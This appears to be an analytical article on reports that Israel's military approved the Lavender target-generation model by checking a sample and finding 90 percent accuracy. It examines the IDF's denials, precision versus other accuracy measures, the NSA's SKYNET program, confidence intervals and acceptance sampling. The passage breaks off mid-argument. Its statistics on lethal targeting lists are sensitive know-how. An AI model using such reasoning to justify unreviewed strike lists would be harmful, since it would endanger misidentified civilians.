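# Approving a Target-Generation Model by Its Sampled Accuracy

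## What was reported about Lavender, and what Israel denies

A target-generation model is software that scores people or places and nominates those above a set score as possible targets for attack. An army that uses one must decide how much its officers check before they act on a nomination. They can review the evidence on every person nominated, or they can check a sample, calculate what share of it was right, and rely on that result for everyone else on the list. Sampling saves an enormous amount of labor, but it is much less obvious whether it is good enough when the list is of people to kill.

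The best-known case is Lavender, a system that Israeli intelligence officers used in the war in Gaza that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. It became public on 3 April 2024, when +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published the journalist Yuval Abraham's investigation, *‘Lavender’* (2024). Intelligence officers told him that the army had checked a sample of Lavender's nominations, found 90 percent correct, and then let officers adopt its lists with almost no examination of the people on them. The Israeli military denies this, saying that Lavender is a database and that an analyst must examine every target.

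### The ordinary route from suspicion to strike

The Israel Defense Forces describes its official procedure on a web page published in June 2024 and last updated on 19 October 2026. According to the IDF (2024), an analyst first collects the intelligence held on a person, which may include intercepted calls, aerial images, informants' reports and captured documents. The analyst must establish that the person meets a legal definition, either by belonging to an organized armed group such as Hamas's military wing or by taking a direct part in hostilities. An authorized intelligence officer must approve the identification before the case goes to an operational commander, who was not involved in identifying the target. The commander consults other specialists, weighs the expected military gain against the expected harm to civilians, and decides whether to strike.

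Officers called the identification stage "incrimination". In earlier wars, Abraham's sources said, an officer had to cross-check the evidence that a man was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, find his address and contact details, and learn in real time when he was at home. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) reports that, according to people who had developed targets in those wars, each case was discussed before a legal adviser signed off on it. The results went into a "target bank", which the New York Times investigation *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) describes as a database of hundreds of militants and locations that officers had already researched and vetted.

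The process starts with a model that scores each person in a population. Whoever runs the model picks a cut-off score, and everyone above it becomes a nomination, meaning a person the model proposes as a target. People also set the rule for approving nominations. Under per-target review, someone examines the evidence on each nomination before approving it, so the model only helps the analyst decide where to look. Under model-level approval, the army permits the use of all the model's nominations because a checked sample met an error rate the army was willing to accept.

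Suppose a model nominates 10,000 people. Under per-target review, someone who can reject the nomination reads each person's file. Under model-level approval, checkers read perhaps 300 files, and a commander makes one decision that also covers the 9,700 people whose files nobody opened, and possibly anyone the model nominates next month. If a man is on the list because he bought a second-hand phone from a militant, an analyst who reads his file might find that out. Under model-level approval, nobody reads his file unless it is in the sample. The army can use the sample to estimate how many such men are on its list, but it can't tell which of the unread files are theirs.

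Under model-level approval, the model's output determines whether a person is treated as a militant, but a commander can still weigh the harm to the people around him. In the Lavender account, one officer said that permission to bomb remained subject to an examination of collateral damage. A military can therefore truthfully say that a commander approved a strike even if nobody examined whether the target was a militant.

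### The account of 3 April 2024

Abraham's sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had used AI to find targets. He doesn't name them, though he identifies some by an initial.

Some of the background to their story was already public. In 2021 a book appeared in English under the pen name "Brigadier General Y.S.", whom Abraham identified as the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the National Security Agency. The author argued for a machine that would relieve the human "bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. Two years later the head of the unit's AI center, known only as Colonel Yoav, told a conference in Tel Aviv about a system that locates "dangerous people" when operators give it a list of people the military has already incriminated. *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*, published by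 Israel Defense, reports him saying that the system did in seconds what had once taken hundreds of investigators weeks. In footage of the lecture that Abraham obtained, the colonel described ranking the results and setting a threshold, and stressed that "people of flesh and blood" make the final decisions.

According to the officers, the army had bombed only senior commanders in their homes before 7 October. It then made every operative of Hamas's military wing a target, whatever his rank. Kingsley dates the change to an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October, which let mid-ranking officers go after the lowest-ranking fighters. The air force ran through much of the target bank within days, and B., a senior officer, told Abraham that Israel had not routinely tracked junior militants before the war. The army therefore lacked the files that an ordinary review starts from for most of the people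 it now wanted to find.

According to Abraham, Lavender draws on surveillance data about most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Engineers gave it information on known operatives of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and the software looked for the characteristics they shared in everyone else. It gave almost every person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The Unit 8200 commander's book gives examples of telling characteristics, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. The book does not mention Lavender by name, so these examples show the kind of sign such a system uses but may not be the ones Lavender used.

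At first officers treated Lavender's lists as an auxiliary aid. About two weeks into the war, around 21 October 2023, intelligence personnel had "manually" checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected, and the army authorized its sweeping use. The check had found Lavender 90 percent accurate in identifying a person's affiliation with Hamas (a figure that can mean several things). From then on, the sources said, officers were in effect to treat a nomination as an order, with no duty to find out why the software had picked someone or to look at the raw intelligence behind the choice. The only remaining check was to confirm that the target was male, for which B. allowed about 20 seconds.

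B. also remembered the change as more gradual than a single authorization suggests. He said officers at first ran checks to make sure that the machine was not confused, and "at some point" came to rely on it. The two accounts are compatible, since the army could give permission on one day and officers could take several weeks to make full use of it. But they leave it unclear how much checking officers did in the days before and after the approval.

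Four of the six officers said Lavender marked about 37,000 Palestinians, most of them supposedly junior. B. called this the peak and said the total kept changing because it depended on where the army set the bar for a Hamas operative. Changing the cut-off score also affects the error rate. The figure counts people the system nominated, not people Israel attacked or people confirmed to be militants, though it has been read both ways. The Guardian set it beside prewar American and Israeli estimates of 25,000 to 30,000 members for Hamas's military wing. That comparison is suggestive but weaker than it seems, because Lavender was also used to find members of Islamic Jihad.

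A man's nomination did not by itself lead to a strike on his house. Officers first had to enter his name into tracking software, one version of which was called "Where's Daddy?", and the software alerted them when he came home. According to the sources, officers entered several thousand people in the first two weeks, including all the members of Hamas's elite Nukhba force and anyone who had crossed into Israel on 7 October. One source said that a few weeks later they were entering everyone Lavender had marked. Another recalled adding about 1,200 names on his own initiative on a day when the number of attacks had dropped. He said that this made sense to him at the time and that in retrospect it looked like a serious decision. It is hard to imagine him doing this if each name had needed an analyst's signature, and it shows how far down the ranks the remaining decisions can fall once a general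 permission is in place.

One officer said there was no "zero-error" policy. "Mistakes were treated statistically," he said. By his account, an officer who did not know whether the machine was right about a particular man would go ahead because he knew it was right often enough.

Some of the sources defended this. B. said that he trusted a statistical mechanism far more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another thought that a junior militant was not worth an intelligence officer's time, and that in war one accepts the margin of error, including the risk of attacking the wrong person. These arguments have merit, since grieving and exhausted people do make bad reviewers and analysts' hours were scarce. But the defenders assumed that the margin of error was known, and their confidence in that rested on the sample.

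### The Guardian's version

The Guardian also reported the same testimony, which Abraham's publishers had shared with it before publication. Its report therefore adds little independent support for the six officers' account, apart from what other sources told the paper about earlier wars. Some of the report's details still matter for judging the approval.

According to the Guardian, Unit 8200 had developed Lavender, and in the first few weeks of the war it refined the algorithm and adjusted the search parameters. It then randomly sampled the predictions, cross-checked them, and concluded that the system was 90 percent accurate. If that is right, the unit that built the tool also assessed its accuracy. The military then approved Lavender as, in the Guardian's phrase, a "target recommendation tool". An officer can turn down a recommendation, but Abraham's sources describe something much closer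 to an instruction.

Both reports attribute the sample test to "the sources" without saying how many, though they attribute the figure of 37,000 to four. Neither indicates that any of the six sources took part in the checking. One had worked with the data science team that trained Lavender, but he spoke to Abraham about the training data, which he said included civil defense workers. An investigator would want to know whether the account of the test and its result, the central fact in the case, came from people who carried it out or from people who heard about it afterwards.

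### The military's replies

The IDF told +972 and Local Call that its AI systems were "auxiliary tools that assist officers in the process of incrimination", and that an analyst had to examine each target independently. The Guardian then printed a longer IDF statement as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024). In it, the IDF said that it used no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". UPI (2024) reported that the military's spokesman Nadav Shoshani publicly defended the use of Lavender on 7 April.

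The October 2026 version of the June 2024 page keeps this position and extends it. According to the IDF, Lavender organizes and connects existing information about operatives in Gaza, and nobody may identify a person as a legitimate target solely because he appears in it. The IDF adds that such tools can never be the sole basis for a target, "regardless of how accurate they are". This rules out approving a model on the strength of a sample, whether its accuracy is 90 percent or 99. The military has therefore never defended the practice that its officers described, and the dispute is over what happened.

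Much of the wording in Israel's replies concerns rules, such as directives that require an independent examination and procedures that require an individual assessment. These rules cannot refute officers who say that their units stopped examining nominations in October 2023, although they would make that conduct a breach. The phrase about "confirmed" operatives doesn't answer the officers either. Nobody had claimed that the people on the list were confirmed, and the officers' complaint was that the army attacked them without confirming anything.

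In other parts of its replies, the IDF flatly denies factual claims, and these denials are harder to reconcile with what the military had already told the public. Colonel Yoav had described software that locates dangerous people by learning from a list of known ones. That software may have been a different system from Lavender, the military may have retired it by 2023, or the IDF may distinguish between locating a dangerous person and identifying an operative. The IDF has not explained. It does acknowledge that another system, Habsora ("the Gospel"), suggests buildings and other objects for an analyst to investigate. For people, it acknowledges only a database. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a comparison of the two accounts on an international law blog, notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

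### What later accounts add

Other newsrooms could at first do little except repeat the story. A day after it broke, Meyer (2024) wrote in Fortune, in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war*, that all the sources were unnamed and that the magazine could not verify their accounts.

The closest thing to an independent check was Kingsley's investigation that December, which drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. Sixteen soldiers and officials described a group of databases, including Lavender, that listed the phone numbers and home addresses of suspected militants. Six officers said the data was sometimes out of date, and at least eight said the amount of verification varied from unit to unit. Some officers would confirm a man as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his own role in Hamas's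 military wing. Three officers said that in other units, a listing in Lavender was enough. The military denied that this was policy and said superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

This supports Abraham on the most important point, since three officers told another newspaper that some units treated a listing as sufficient evidence. But Abraham's officers describe a permission that covered the whole army, while Kingsley's say that practice varied and some units still required other evidence. Kingsley's description of Lavender as a store of phone numbers and addresses is also closer to the IDF's "database" than to a machine that ranks the whole population. Both descriptions can be true if the scores were used to compile the list. Outsiders cannot tell whether any of Kingsley's three officers were also among Abraham's six. The account of the sample test still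 rests on Abraham's sources alone, because the three officers described their units' practice but not the reason for it.

The accounts of 2026 mostly build on this material. In September the documentary *Naza*, by Abraham and Rachel Szor, in which soldiers describe the army's targeting methods, won the special jury prize at the Venice film festival. The German outlet netzpolitik.org then published an interview, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), with the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak, who had published a paper on Lavender in June. Both researchers repeat the account of a score from 1 to 100 and an adjustable threshold. Rehak adds that the system uses positive-unlabeled learning, in which software learns from known members of a group and a large remainder whose status nobody has recorded. If he is right, nobody gave Lavender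 a set of confirmed civilians to learn from. Woodcock also says that the Israeli military describes Lavender as an advanced system to track down and target militants. That does not match the IDF's published statements, so her remark does not establish that the IDF has admitted this.

Ben Daniel (2026) makes a somewhat different charge in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, published by +972 on 30 November. He argues that AI sped up the production of targets and also made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. On this view, the nominations mattered partly as paperwork. This is a hostile interpretation, but it gives an investigator something concrete to check, namely whether the file on a given target contains evidence about that person or only the fact that he was on the list.

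### Common ground, and the missing documents

Abraham's sources and the IDF agree that Lavender exists, that it holds information linking people in Gaza to armed groups, and that intelligence personnel used it during the war. They also agree that a member of Hamas's military wing is a lawful target whatever his rank; one of Abraham's more critical sources called this "clearly permitted", and the IDF said the same in its statement. The military acknowledged to The New York Times that its rules of engagement changed after 7 October. The two sides disagree about whether anyone established, person by person, that the people the military attacked were members.

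The officers' side of that dispute rests on anonymous sources, whose word is the only evidence for the sample, the 90 percent, the approval two weeks into the war, and the 37,000. The idea of ranking people and choosing a threshold has somewhat firmer support, because Colonel Yoav spoke about it on the record. Anonymity is no reason to dismiss the rest, since these were serving officers describing secret work, several of them incriminated themselves, and the Times heard a similar story about some units. A legal adviser could reasonably treat the account as credible enough to demand an answer but too thin to settle responsibility for any single strike. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the London defense institute RUSI written nearly nine months into the war, says that outsiders cannot fully gauge whether the claims are true without full access to the IDF's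 systems.

Neither the military nor the journalists have published the exact size of the sample, and "several hundred" could mean 200 or 900. They also haven't published the rules that the checkers followed, including what evidence made a nomination correct, what they did with doubtful cases, and whether they could see the machine's score while they judged. There is also no published record of which version of the model the checkers tested, or at which cut-off. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was still adjusting the software in those same weeks, so the version that passed may not be the version that officers went on to use.

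Above all, nobody has produced the approval itself. Such an order would be signed and dated, and it should state which units it covered, whether it lapsed when the model or the cut-off changed, and what error rate the army had decided to accept before it saw the result. Without the order, there is no way to tell whether 90 percent met a standard the army had set in advance, or whether commanders saw the figure first and then decided to accept it.

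## What "90 percent accurate" can mean

If the officers' account is right, the army checked several hundred of Lavender's nominations and found 90 percent of them correct. A commander who hears only that the system is "90 percent accurate" could reasonably think that Lavender classifies nine in ten Gazans correctly, that it finds nine in ten militants, or that nine in ten of the people it nominates are militants. A model can do very well on one of these measures and very badly on another, so a commander who confuses them can be wrong by a factor of five about how many people on his list belong there.

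### Five measures and one invented population

The people the model has scored fall into four groups, depending on whether they belong to the armed group and whether they score above the cut-off. Members above the cut-off are correct nominations, and members below it are missed. Non-members above it are wrong nominations, and non-members below it are correctly left alone. The usual measures are all fractions calculated from the number of people in each group.

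An invented example makes these meanings easier to compare. Its numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates of Lavender's performance. A model scores 1,000,000 people, of whom 30,000 are members. It finds 60 percent of the members and wrongly flags 0.2 percent of everyone else, so it nominates 18,000 members and 1,940 non-members and misses 12,000 members.

| Measure | Formula | In the invented example |
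|---|---|---|
| Precision | right nominations ÷ all nominations | 18,000 ÷ 19,940 = 90 percent |
| Overall accuracy | (right nominations + non-members left alone) ÷ everyone scored | 986,060 ÷ 1,000,000 = 98.6 percent |
| False positive rate | wrong nominations ÷ all non-members | 1,940 ÷ 970,000 = 0.2 percent |
| Miss rate | missed members ÷ all members | 12,000 ÷ 30,000 = 40 percent |
| Base rate | all members ÷ everyone scored | 30,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 3 percent |

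Precision matters most to anyone deciding whether to act on the list, because it is the chance that a person picked at random from the list belongs on it.

Overall accuracy is the most flattering number in the table and the least useful. Software that nominated nobody would be 97 percent accurate on this population, since it would be right about all 970,000 non-members. An overall accuracy of 90 percent would therefore be very poor, because the model would make 100,000 mistakes. If 12,000 of those were missed members, the other 88,000 would be wrong nominations, compared with 18,000 right ones, and precision would be 17 percent.

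The false positive rate has its own weakness because it depends on whom the testers count. Suppose half of the million people are women, none of them is a member, and the model flags none of them. If the testers leave the women out, the list of nominations and its precision stay the same, but the false positive rate doubles to about 0.4 percent. An army that scores nearly everyone in a territory will get a low false positive rate partly because it includes people who could hardly be fighters.

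### What the reported sample could have measured

According to Abraham, the checkers drew their random sample from people Lavender had already selected. Such a sample can measure precision but none of the other four measures, because it excludes everyone below the cut-off, both the members the model missed and the non-members it correctly did not select.

The 90 percent figure is much more likely to be precision than overall accuracy, although the Guardian's version is looser. It describes a random sample of Lavender's "predictions", which could include predictions that someone was not a militant. But B., the senior officer, understood the result as a statement about the list. He told Abraham that checks had found the system right only 90 percent of the time, which Abraham takes to mean that 10 percent of the people slated for assassination were not in Hamas's military wing.

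The IDF maintains that Lavender is a database, which it regularly updates and whose data it verifies. On that account, "90 percent accurate" would have to refer instead to whether the database's records are true, for example whether a phone number belongs to the man listed beside it. Every record about a man could be true without his being a militant, so verifying the data would not measure the precision of a list of suspects.

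To estimate how many militants the model missed, the army would have needed a second sample, from the people Lavender had not nominated. Checking that sample is much harder. In the invented example, about 1.2 percent of the people below the cut-off are members, so someone who examined 500 of them thoroughly would expect to find about six. The checkers would also have less to work with, because armies tend to hold little intelligence on the people a model does not nominate. Nobody has reported that the army tried to do this.

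Precision at least lets us calculate how many people were wrongly listed. If 90 percent held for the peak list of 37,000, about 33,300 of the people on it were militants and 3,700 were not. In a population of 2.3 million, 3,700 mistakes give a false positive rate of about 0.16 percent. A spokesman could therefore truthfully say that the system wrongly flags fewer than two civilians in a thousand, even though one in ten people on its list is there by mistake.

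The 90 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the peak list of 37,000, though, because together they imply 33,300 militants. Even if Lavender had found all 30,000 members in the highest prewar estimate for Hamas's military wing, another 3,300 would have had to come from Islamic Jihad. If it found only 60 percent of members, like the invented model, the two groups together would have needed about 55,000. The estimates may have been too low, or the army may have counted people as members whom the estimates left out. Precision at the peak may instead have been lower than 90 percent, which would fit B.'s recollection that the machine began to bring in civil defense personnel and police officers when the army defined an operative more broadly. The sample could still have been sound for the list the checkers tested, because there is no report that the peak list used the same cut-off.

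### How a tiny error rate spoils a list

If the model in the invented example still found 60 percent of the members but wrongly flagged 1 percent of non-members instead of 0.2 percent, it would produce 9,700 wrong nominations alongside the same 18,000 right ones. Precision would fall from 90 percent to 65, while overall accuracy would fall only from 98.6 percent to 97.8. A commander who watched only overall accuracy would see a slight dip while the share of wrong people on his list rose from one in ten to more than one in three.

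This happens because members are rare. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of members whom the model finds (which is 1 minus the miss rate) and *f* the false positive rate, then:

precision = (*b* × *s*) ÷ (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The first term counts the members on the list and the second counts everyone else on it. In the example population, non-members outnumber members by about 32 to 1. For the list to contain nine members for every non-member, the model has to nominate members at about 290 times the rate it nominates non-members. That is hard to do with phone records and changes of address.

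The base rate also means that precision doesn't belong to the model alone. Run the original model, with its 0.2 percent false positive rate, on another million people of whom only 3,000 are members. It now nominates 1,800 members and 1,994 others, so most of the people on the list are there by mistake, although nobody has touched the software. A precision figure from one district therefore can't simply be carried over to another where armed groups have fewer members. (The same thing can happen in a single place if the base rate falls over time.)

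Computer security has long faced this problem. In a lecture at Berkeley, Weaver (2019) considers a detector that misses 2 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of harmless web addresses. If a server receives 1,000 addresses a day, five of them attacks, the detector raises about one false alarm a day, which is tolerable. If the server receives 10 million addresses a day and still only five are attacks, the detector raises about 10,000 false alarms a day.

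### Moving the cut-off

The people who run a model can't change the base rate, but they can choose the cut-off score. Raising it removes wrong nominations but misses more members, and lowering it does the opposite.

The lawyer Wolf (2025) illustrates this in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, using the reported features of Lavender. No single sign identifies a militant who doesn't wear a uniform, so the software combines many weak ones. In Wolf's example, someone who shows every sign is a member with 99 percent certainty, but militants vary, and only half of them show them all. An army that requires a full match gets a list that is almost entirely right but misses half the militants. If it accepts 90 percent of the signs to catch more of them, it also flags more civilians.

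Wolf calls the 1 in 100 in his example the rate of false positives, but it is the share of nominations that are wrong, or 1 minus precision. The false positive rate in the table above is the share of all non-members that are wrongly nominated. Writers use the phrase in both senses, and in the invented example the first rate is almost fifty times the second, 9.7 percent against 0.2 percent.

Wolf doesn't put numbers on the looser setting. Applying his strict one to the invented population, and making up a looser third setting, gives something like this:

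| Cut-off | Members found | Members missed | Wrong nominations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 15,000 | 15,000 | about 150 | 99 percent |
| Middle | 18,000 | 12,000 | 1,940 | 90 percent |
| Loose | 22,500 | 7,500 | 9,700 | 70 percent |

The names added by loosening the cut-off are less accurate than the whole-list figures in the table. Going from the strict cut-off to the middle one adds 3,000 members and about 1,800 other people, so only 63 percent of the new names are right, even though the list as a whole is 90 percent right. Going from the middle cut-off to the loose one adds 4,500 members and 7,760 others, so only 37 percent of those names are right. As long as higher scores go with a higher chance of membership, the people just above the cut-off are the least reliable names on any list. A sample drawn from the whole list won't show this unless the checkers report results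 separately for high and low scores.

B., an officer who used Lavender, told Abraham that commanders pressed constantly for more targets, and that on a day without any, officers attacked "at a lower threshold". The names they acted on those days had fallen short of the usual threshold, so they were probably right less often than the names on the October list that was sampled.

Commanders have a real military reason to lower the cut-off, because every member the model misses is a fighter who may go on to kill someone. A commander who only ever used the strict setting would leave half of the enemy's force alone. Wolf argues that commanders must quantify both wrong nominations and missed militants and balance them against each other. The reported sample let the army estimate how many wrong nominations came with the cut-off then in use, but not how many militants had scored below it and stayed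 off the list.

The score is also easy to confuse with the accuracy. A person whom Lavender rated 90 was not necessarily 90 percent likely to be a militant. Wolf reads the 1-to-100 rating as a probability, and it may have been meant as one, but relying on it that way would require checking that about nine in ten of the people rated 90 were in fact militants. No published account mentions such a check.

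### SKYNET: 55 million phones

The same arithmetic applies at a much larger scale to an earlier program, whose developers' own figures are public. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) is a set of internal US National Security Agency slides dated 5 June 2012. The agency's analysts wanted to know whether they could use a handful of known al-Qaeda couriers to find others who used their phones in similar ways. They planned to scan about 55 million phones that had been in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan, comparing 80 features of how each phone moved and communicated.

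The testers had the phones of seven known couriers. They held back one phone at a time, trained the software on the rest, and measured how well it could pick out the held-back phone from 100,000 Pakistani phones drawn at random, none of which they assumed belonged to a courier. They then reported the false alarm rate, also called the false positive rate, at the cut-off where the software missed half of the couriers.

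The analysts' first method compared each phone with the couriers' average profile and gave a false alarm rate of 20 percent, which would be 11 million of the 55 million phones. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, lowered the rate to 0.18 percent. The analysts called this very low, "if we're allowed to miss half of them". Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculated that this rate would mean about 99,000 false hits in the full population. The analysts then added training examples from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", and the rate fell to 0.008 percent, which is eight phones in the test set of 100,000 and about 4,400 in the full population.

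The slides do not include an estimate of the number of couriers, so nobody can calculate the precision. But if there had been 1,000, the software would have found 500 of them among some 4,900 flagged phones, and about one flag in ten would have been right. For nine in ten to be right, there would have to have been nearly 80,000 couriers in Pakistan.

The analysts did have some evidence that the software was detecting a real pattern. When they ran it on all 55 million phones, 21 of the 500 highest scorers were already "tasked", or selected by the agency for surveillance. Chance alone would have produced fewer than one. That is a good result for a search tool, but it doesn't mean the precision was 21 in 500, because some of the other 479 may have been couriers too and the agency may have been wrong about some of the 21. Whether the extra training examples helped also depended on the measure.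 They cut the false alarm rate by a factor of more than twenty but slightly worsened another score, which is highest when the hidden couriers rank near the top.

The software picked out Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide ranks him highest only among those who had traveled to Peshawar and Lahore, though news reports have often called him the program's top-rated suspect. Zaidan's job included interviewing insurgents, so it is not surprising that his phone's movements resembled a courier's. The slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda and also notes that he works for Al Jazeera.

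Whether any of this led to strikes is in dispute. The claim that it did comes mainly from *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*, which Christian Grothoff and J.M. Porup published on the technology site Ars Technica in February 2016. They noted that American drones had killed between 2,500 and 4,000 people in Pakistan since 2004 and that a former director of both the CIA and the NSA had said "we kill people based on metadata". They inferred that the software's mistakes might have killed thousands of innocent people. They also quoted Patrick Ball, of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, who called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic".

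Ball's criticism of the testing holds up better than the inference about deaths. Two of the specialists quoted in SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?* had similar worries. One called the training data insufficient and unrepresentative, and the other said that such a small set risked making the results look too good. But nothing in the published slides connects the scores to a strike. The analysts described their findings as preliminary and were looking for couriers, who are useful to an intelligence agency partly because they lead to other people. A second set of slides, also published by The Intercept, lists the courier models alongside other techniques, such as checks for frequent handset swapping and repeated visits to places of interest, followed by triage. When Zaidan sued the US government, believing that he was on a list of people it meant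 to kill, a federal judge dismissed his claim because he had alleged nothing that tied SKYNET's list to such a list. None of this proves that no strike ever drew on the program, but the case that one did is still mostly conjecture.

If SKYNET only produced leads, a list on which one name in ten was right could have been a great success. Analysts would have had 4,900 phones to look into instead of 55 million, and a wrong flag would have wasted some hours and intruded on someone's privacy. The same list would have been monstrous as a list of people to kill. Whether an error rate is acceptable therefore depends on what happens to a person after the software flags him.

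### Questions to ask of an accuracy figure

Anyone who is handed a percentage for a target-generation model can learn a good deal by asking a few things about it:

- What is it a percentage of? If the answer isn't "the people the model nominated", ask for the four counts behind it. An officer who can't supply them, or say which are missing, doesn't know what the figure means.
- How many people did the model nominate at that setting? A 10 percent error rate means 50 wrong people on a list of 500, and 3,700 on a list of 37,000.
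- How many members does the army believe there are, and in what population? If a list is longer than the estimated membership, some of the people on it must be wrong or the estimate must be.
- Did anyone check people below the cut-off? If not, the army doesn't know how many militants the model misses, and it can't say how many more a lower cut-off would find.
- Was the cut-off in the test the one officers are using today, and how often were the names just above it right?
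- Whom did the testers simply assume to be innocent or guilty? The NSA's analysts assumed that 100,000 strangers were not couriers, and their false alarm rates depend on that assumption.
- What does an officer do with a name once the model has produced it? If he opens a file and reads it, he may catch the mistake. If he passes the name on for a strike, the error rate on the list is close to the error rate of the attacks.

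## What a sample of several hundred can show

Suppose the checkers read 300 of Lavender's nominations and found 270 correct. Nobody has published the real numbers, but these fit both "several hundred" and "90 percent". A different 300 nominations from the same list might have included 264 correct ones, or 277. A confidence interval is a range, calculated from the sample, that allows for this chance variation.

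### The range around 90 percent

NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page from the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives a formula that dates from 1927. If *p* is the share of the sample that was correct, *n* is the number of files and *z* is 1.96 (the value for a 95 percent interval), the two limits are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

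With *p* at 0.9 and *n* at 300, the numerator is 0.906 plus or minus 0.035 and the divisor is 1.013. The limits are therefore 0.861 and 0.929, or about 86 and 93 percent. If the army repeatedly drew 300 new files and calculated a range each time, about 95 percent of those ranges would contain the true share. If the true share is between 86 and 93 percent, roughly 2,600 to 5,100 people on a list of 37,000 were there by mistake.

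A sample of 200 or 900 would change the range less than one might expect:

| Files checked | Found correct | Range for the whole list | Wrong people on a list of 37,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 85 to 93 percent | 2,400 to 5,500 |
| 300 | 270 | 86 to 93 percent | 2,600 to 5,100 |
| 900 | 810 | 88 to 92 percent | 3,000 to 4,500 |

The width of the range depends almost entirely on how many files the checkers read. A sample of 300 is less than 1 percent of a list of 37,000, but it is about as informative for that list as for a list of 5,000. If the army's approval was unsound, the size of the sample was probably not the main reason.

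The calculation assumes, among other things, that the checkers drew the files at random, and Abraham's sources did call the sample random. But checkers can bias a random sample by setting aside files that contain too little information to judge. If they drew 360 files, set aside 60 and found 270 of the other 300 correct, they would report 90 percent accuracy, although the true figure for all the files they drew could be as low as 75 percent. A model would probably also make the most mistakes on files with so little information.

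The sample must also come from the list that officers went on to use. There is no evidence that the checkers sampled the peak list of 37,000, so applying the range to that list is only an illustration. The checkers must also have judged the files correctly. If they counted some civil defense workers as militants, the formula would still give 86 to 93 percent.

### A good average with a bad quarter

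Suppose that 225 of the 300 files had high scores and 75 were near the cut-off. If 216 of the high-scoring files were right (96 percent) and 54 of the files near the cut-off were right (72 percent), the total is again 270, or 90 percent. A commander who heard only "90 percent" would not know that more than a quarter of the people near the cut-off were on the list by mistake. If the whole list of 37,000 had the same mix and error rates, 9,250 people would be near the cut-off, and they would include 2,590 of the list's 3,700 mistakes. By dropping that group, the army would leave out 6,660 genuine militants and avoid 70 percent of its errors. Commanders might disagree about whether to do this, but they can't consider it if they only have the average.

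The checkers could separate the two groups after drawing the sample, but only 75 files would come from near the cut-off, and the same formula gives a range of 61 to 81 percent for that group. It is better to divide the list into groups first and draw a set number of files from each, which statisticians call stratified sampling. The army might read 300 files from the high scorers and 300 from near the cut-off. To estimate accuracy for the whole list, it would have to weight each group's result by its share of the list. Adding the results without weighting them would give 504 correct files out of 600, or 84 percent, because the weaker group would make up half of the sample but only a quarter of the list.

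Small groups most need to be checked separately, because the overall accuracy can hide errors about them. Suppose police officers and civil defense workers made up 2 percent of a list of 37,000, or 740 people, and the model were wrong about every one of them. A random sample of 300 would include about six of them, and those six mistakes would lower the measured accuracy by only two percentage points.

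The officers' accounts suggest which groups to check besides the score bands. Age matters because one source told Abraham that Lavender marked some minors. Operatives were normally over 17, he said, "but that was not a condition". Occupation matters because, sources said, police and civil defense workers can have communication patterns like those of militants. District matters because precision falls where armed groups have fewer members.

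The kind of evidence behind a nomination may matter more than any of these. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man". Others involved people who shared a militant's name and nickname. An army should therefore know the accuracy of nominations that rested mainly on a phone separately from the accuracy of those that an informant or a captured document also supported. A model may also use much cruder signs. Opinio Juris gives the hypothetical example of a model that looks for men of fighting age connected to someone in Hamas's political, military or administrative apparatus. People nominated on such grounds should be counted as a separate group.

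No army can check every combination of characteristics. Five characteristics with three levels each make 243 groups, and reading 300 files from each would mean 72,900 files, about twice as many as the list contains. The checkers have to choose a few groups in advance, preferably the ones where they most expect trouble. If they search dozens of groups afterwards, some will look bad by chance.

### Passing a batch on a sample

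Manufacturers have long approved whole batches of goods by testing a sample. According to NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, the US military first applied this method to bullets in the Second World War. Testing every bullet would leave none to ship, but testing none could mean finding out in battle that they didn't work. Inspectors therefore test a random sample and use the result to accept or reject the whole lot. NIST stresses that the main purpose is to make this decision, not to estimate the lot's quality.

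In 1950, the American military merged several sets of wartime tables into a standard, MIL-STD-105. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted it with minor changes in 1974, according to NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan*. ISO published the latest international edition, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes*, in January 2026. All of these plans start from an accepted defect level, which ISO describes as the highest acceptable average percentage of defective items. The producer and the buyer agree on this level before inspection.

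A sample can mislead the inspector in two ways. He may reject a good lot, which is the producer's risk, or accept a bad one, which is the consumer's risk. CQE Academy's *Acceptance Sampling* (2019), a training text for quality engineers, gives the most common targets as 5 percent for the producer's risk and 10 percent for the consumer's. To see how this works with a target list, suppose that the army's rule had been to approve the list if at least 270 of 300 files were correct:

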